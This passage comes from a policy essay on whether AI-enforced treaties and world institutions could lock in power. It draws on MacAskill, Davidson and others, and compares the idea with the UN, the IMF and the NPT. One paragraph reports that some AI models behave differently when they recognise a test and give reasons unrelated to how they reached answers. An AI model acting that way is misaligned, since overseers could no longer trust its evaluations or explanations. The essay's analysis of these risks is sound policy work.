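3. *Check for drift.* An AI that learns on the job might come to want something else. The institution could restart the original version for hard cases, brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. It could also reset working systems often.
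4. *Hold off everyone else.* If the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, its loyal systems could outnumber its opponents and watch them.

MacAskill compares the third step to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. He thinks two countries could also make a binding treaty this way, without either dominating the other, if both built their police and military AIs to obey it.

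*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a milder version, in which an AI agent obeys its government except when an order would break a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would look up the relevant provisions, weigh the possible readings, and refuse if a breach seemed too likely. If American and British forces had relied in 2003 on agents that followed the UN Charter, those agents would have refused to invade Iraq unless they accepted the two governments' argument that the 1990 authorisation still applied.

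If it worked, this would make AI-era institutions far more durable than those of 1945. It would also block useful reinterpretations, such as the reading of the UN Charter that allowed peacekeeping. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that founders could allow change through chosen routes, such as a democratic vote, and make the institution stable against everything else. The amendment rule would then matter even more than it does in the Charter, because nobody could work around a member that blocked a change.

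### Alignment, verification and outside challengers

The first premise is that designers can align an AI, meaning that it reliably does what they intend. This is still an unsolved technical problem, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that enforcement needs only an easier version of alignment. The systems could be slow, expensive and only about as capable as people, because a dominant institution could ban competing AIs. But an institution that is still competing for dominance cannot rely on slow and expensive systems.

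Present AI systems also have faults that would matter if they interpreted international law. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that some models adjust their behaviour when they recognise a test, and that some give reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, language models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law, but then ignored that method and searched the general literature, including reports by non-profits. Such an interpreter might often be right, but a government that lost a case would have good grounds to reject the ruling.

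The second premise is that each side can verify the other's compliance. *Law Following AI 3* argues that a state will be reluctant to sign an agreement if the other side cannot show that its AI agents will comply. MacAskill assumes that people will learn to read an AI's goals from its weights, the numbers that make up the model, but claims only that this is possible "in principle at least". Governments could publish the instructions they give their AIs, but each would still have to check that the other's systems ran on them. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that this would need less intrusive inspection than arms control, which seems optimistic for military systems. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in Soviet nuclear plants, and a government would have similar reasons to keep rivals away from the software that runs its army. Even if its AI agents complied, a government could give a forbidden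 task to human soldiers.

The third premise is that no outsider can challenge the institution. The longest lifespans that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to found it and give it the means to defend itself. No postwar body has had both. Watching everyone would also be expensive at first. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade in the past, and at those rates the yearly cost per person would be between about $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

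Even if all three premises held, governments might not want such an institution. The great powers at San Francisco refused rules that others could enforce against them, and an AGI-enforced treaty would impose such rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody may choose to build an institution that they could not later change. MacAskill, however, expects some treaties to appeal to both parties because a treaty would spare them the losses of a war.

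### Power that shifts within years

The economic ranking of countries changed slowly after 1945. The American share of world output took decades to halve, and IMF members had time to argue about each adjustment. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether AI could change the ranking much faster, though he calls his analysis speculative.

When every country grows at the same steady rate, their shares of world output don't change. AGI could end this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. In Davidson's simplest model, a country's output after *t* years is

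Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose that one country starts with 60 per cent of world output and initially grows by 10 per cent a year:

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 6 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
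| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year ten, so it has to fail before then. But the leader's share has already risen a lot by year nine.

Davidson cautions, however, that countries that trade grow as a bloc, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three-quarters. A leader would need more than half of world output. He thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70 per cent if it had the effect that industrialisation had on Britain, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. The leader would also have to restrict trade with the countries it meant to outgrow, which would be costly because no country makes everything it needs.

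The most worrying objection in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI systems would be most profitable if they worked with factories and workers abroad, so they might teach German companies to build advanced robots in Germany. The paper concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the copying. A comment on the LessWrong version argues that leaks would become rare once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets. This might protect the research, but foreign buyers could still take robots apart and copy them.

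If the leader did reach 98 per cent of world output, it could soon ignore the institution and the other founders' votes. Britain's veto still matters, although Britain has lost power, because the Security Council's other members still care whether a resolution passes. The junior founders of an AGI project would have nothing left to withhold that the leader needed. *Treaty-Following AI* raises a similar worry about promises to share the benefits of AI, which a state could drop once it was far ahead. The article proposes having AI agents carry out the promise, which works only if the leader cannot replace the agents.

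The leader's own share could become permanent instead. A lead in technology fades when everyone reaches the limits of what technology can do. Davidson thinks a country could keep its lead by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Founding votes that decided who could claim those resources might matter for as long as the resources lasted. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) want an AGI project's votes to stay fixed, so that no country could win more by creating millions of digital citizens. They concede that fixed votes could end up badly out of proportion.

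This difference would make a balance among founders less durable than in 1945, and a runaway leader's privilege more durable. If copying stays easy, neither effect would occur, and shares would probably shift gradually, as they have at the IMF.

### Companies as well as states

Only governments signed the UN Charter, the Bretton Woods agreements and the NPT. At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres said that power used to shift between countries but is now moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica. He said the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for this. He has an interest in the argument because he wants governments to reform the UN and let it lead. He also said that two countries and a few companies have the capacity to turn AI into weapons, so by his own account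 states have not lost all their power.

A treaty among states would be less durable if it left out some of the organisations it needed to control. Companies also merge, fail and change owners more often than states do, so a privilege for a named company would probably look outdated sooner than France's permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Comsat, for example, kept its privilege of managing Intelsat's satellites for only about fifteen years.

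The main reply is that every company operates under some government. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is less likely than a state to become a de facto world government, because the company's own government starts with far more force and could take it over. Davidson estimates that a company with $1 trillion of factories and machines, and nine months before rivals caught up, would have to double its capital every month to pass the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He first estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months, though he later decided that faster growth was more plausible.

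Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, wrote in July 2026 that the US government had used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline, then two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. He worries that such arrangements between laboratories and their host governments are already becoming the lasting rules for AI. If so, a treaty that bound the host governments would reach the companies too. But the treaty would have to include the United States and China, and he sees little willingness in either country to open its laboratories to a multilateral body.

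Other countries have some leverage as customers. allAfrica reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the power to shut off a foreign AI model to be "a condition of the sale". President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market. Such conditions help a small country only if the seller would rather accept them than lose the customer.

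### No war and no victors

The UN's founders were winning a war that had discredited the League, brought the main Allies together, and left Germany and Japan unable to object. AI has produced no defeated side, and no group of states agrees that it has won. Political attention to AI has grown a great deal. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI, in July, was not meant to produce a treaty, GDN Online reports.

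Without such an occasion, governments are less likely to found an institution with binding powers, and any they do found is likely to be less durable. If the United States and its allies set up an AGI project without China, they would face a strong opponent from the start. The UN's founders faced no comparable opponent, because the defeated states were under occupation and the Soviet Union was a member.

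Institutions can also be founded in peacetime. The IAEA, Intelsat and the NPT all date from the Cold War, and the NPT has lasted more than fifty years. But they required much less of the strongest states than the Baruch Plan would have. A disaster involving AI might push governments to found institutions, as the war did in 1945, but they might blame each other instead.

### Years of planning and the pace of AI

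Pasvolsky began planning a postwar organisation six years before the San Francisco conference. START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of work, according to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that the technology was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). In the growth example above, if work on a treaty took as long as it did for START, the leader's share of world output would rise from 60 to 86 per cent in that time.

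The UN Charter is a reason to doubt that rules made worse by haste will be less durable. Its drafters did not know about the atomic bomb, and Dulles called the result obsolete, but most of the text is still in force eighty years later. A poorly suited rule can survive if someone who benefits from it can block its repeal.

Accascina takes hope from the IAEA, which governments founded between 1953 and 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals. He thinks those four years fixed its design for the next seventy, but the standard agreement for inspecting non-nuclear members of the NPT dates from 1971. The agency's history suggests that governments can found a body quickly and add its most important powers later, which is less reassuring if AI keeps advancing in the meantime.

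Speed could also make leaders want more durable institutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reason that if AI accelerated technological and political change, people might live through great upheaval in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to stay safe and in power for their own lifetimes would then need much more stable institutions than they have now. Once they had set up the surveillance and enforcement, making the arrangement last for centuries might take little extra effort.

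### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could also become entrenched in stages, without planning to rule forever. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, the leaders of a world government might be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more.

Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how the risk of failure changes. If each stage carries a 10 per cent risk, the leaders have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, but they will eventually lose power. If the risk halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5 and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. MacAskill's argument depends on something like the second pattern, which he expects mainly because of AI enforcement.

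The United States did something similar on a small scale at the IMF, when it used its veto over amendments to secure a higher voting threshold that would protect the veto later. But it needed the other members' consent, and a world government with loyal AI systems might not need anyone's consent.

MacAskill also describes a benign version, in which leaders could keep extending the month-long pause he proposes, or his convention could adopt a constitution for one year and renew it. Jacob Watts, a commenter on the MacAskill post, objected that leaders who want power keep wanting it, whereas people who pause to think may change their minds about pausing. He added that a series of ever longer constitutions would itself be a gradual lock-in. The same problem affects interim arrangements such as the one planned for MacAskill's AGI project. A five-year limit restrains the leading founder only if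 that founder cannot use the five years to secure the next term.

### The sceptics' case

One objection, which MacAskill raises himself, is that civilisation has always been in flux and almost nothing has had permanent effects. He answers that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. This analogy assumes what he needs to show, because a wheel slows down through friction and nobody has shown that history does. His better argument is that rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes, and that technology might remove these limits. But death may matter less than he supposes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power in other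 ways, so lock-in depends more on AI preventing coups and invasions than on rulers living longer.

Sceptics also doubt that AI will change the world quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar list a possible future in which progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Adoption is uneven too. According to a brief from the UN's scientific panel, models still perform far worse in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles (allAfrica). If AI spreads through the economy over decades, founding shares will go out of date slowly, as they did after 1945. Military power could still shift faster, because an army can adopt a new weapon without waiting for the rest of the economy.

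The last objection is to arguing from a single case, because writers tend to choose the precedent that suits their proposal. Accascina, who wants inspectors in AI laboratories, cites the IAEA. MacAskill cites Intelsat and the UN's founding, and MIRI's researchers borrow from the NPT. All four precedents are institutions that governments succeeded in founding, so they provide little evidence of how often such attempts fail. The 1946 talks on atomic energy resemble an AI transition more closely than the San Francisco conference does. They concerned a new technology in which one state was ahead of an undefeated rival that was catching up fast, and they produced no lasting institution.
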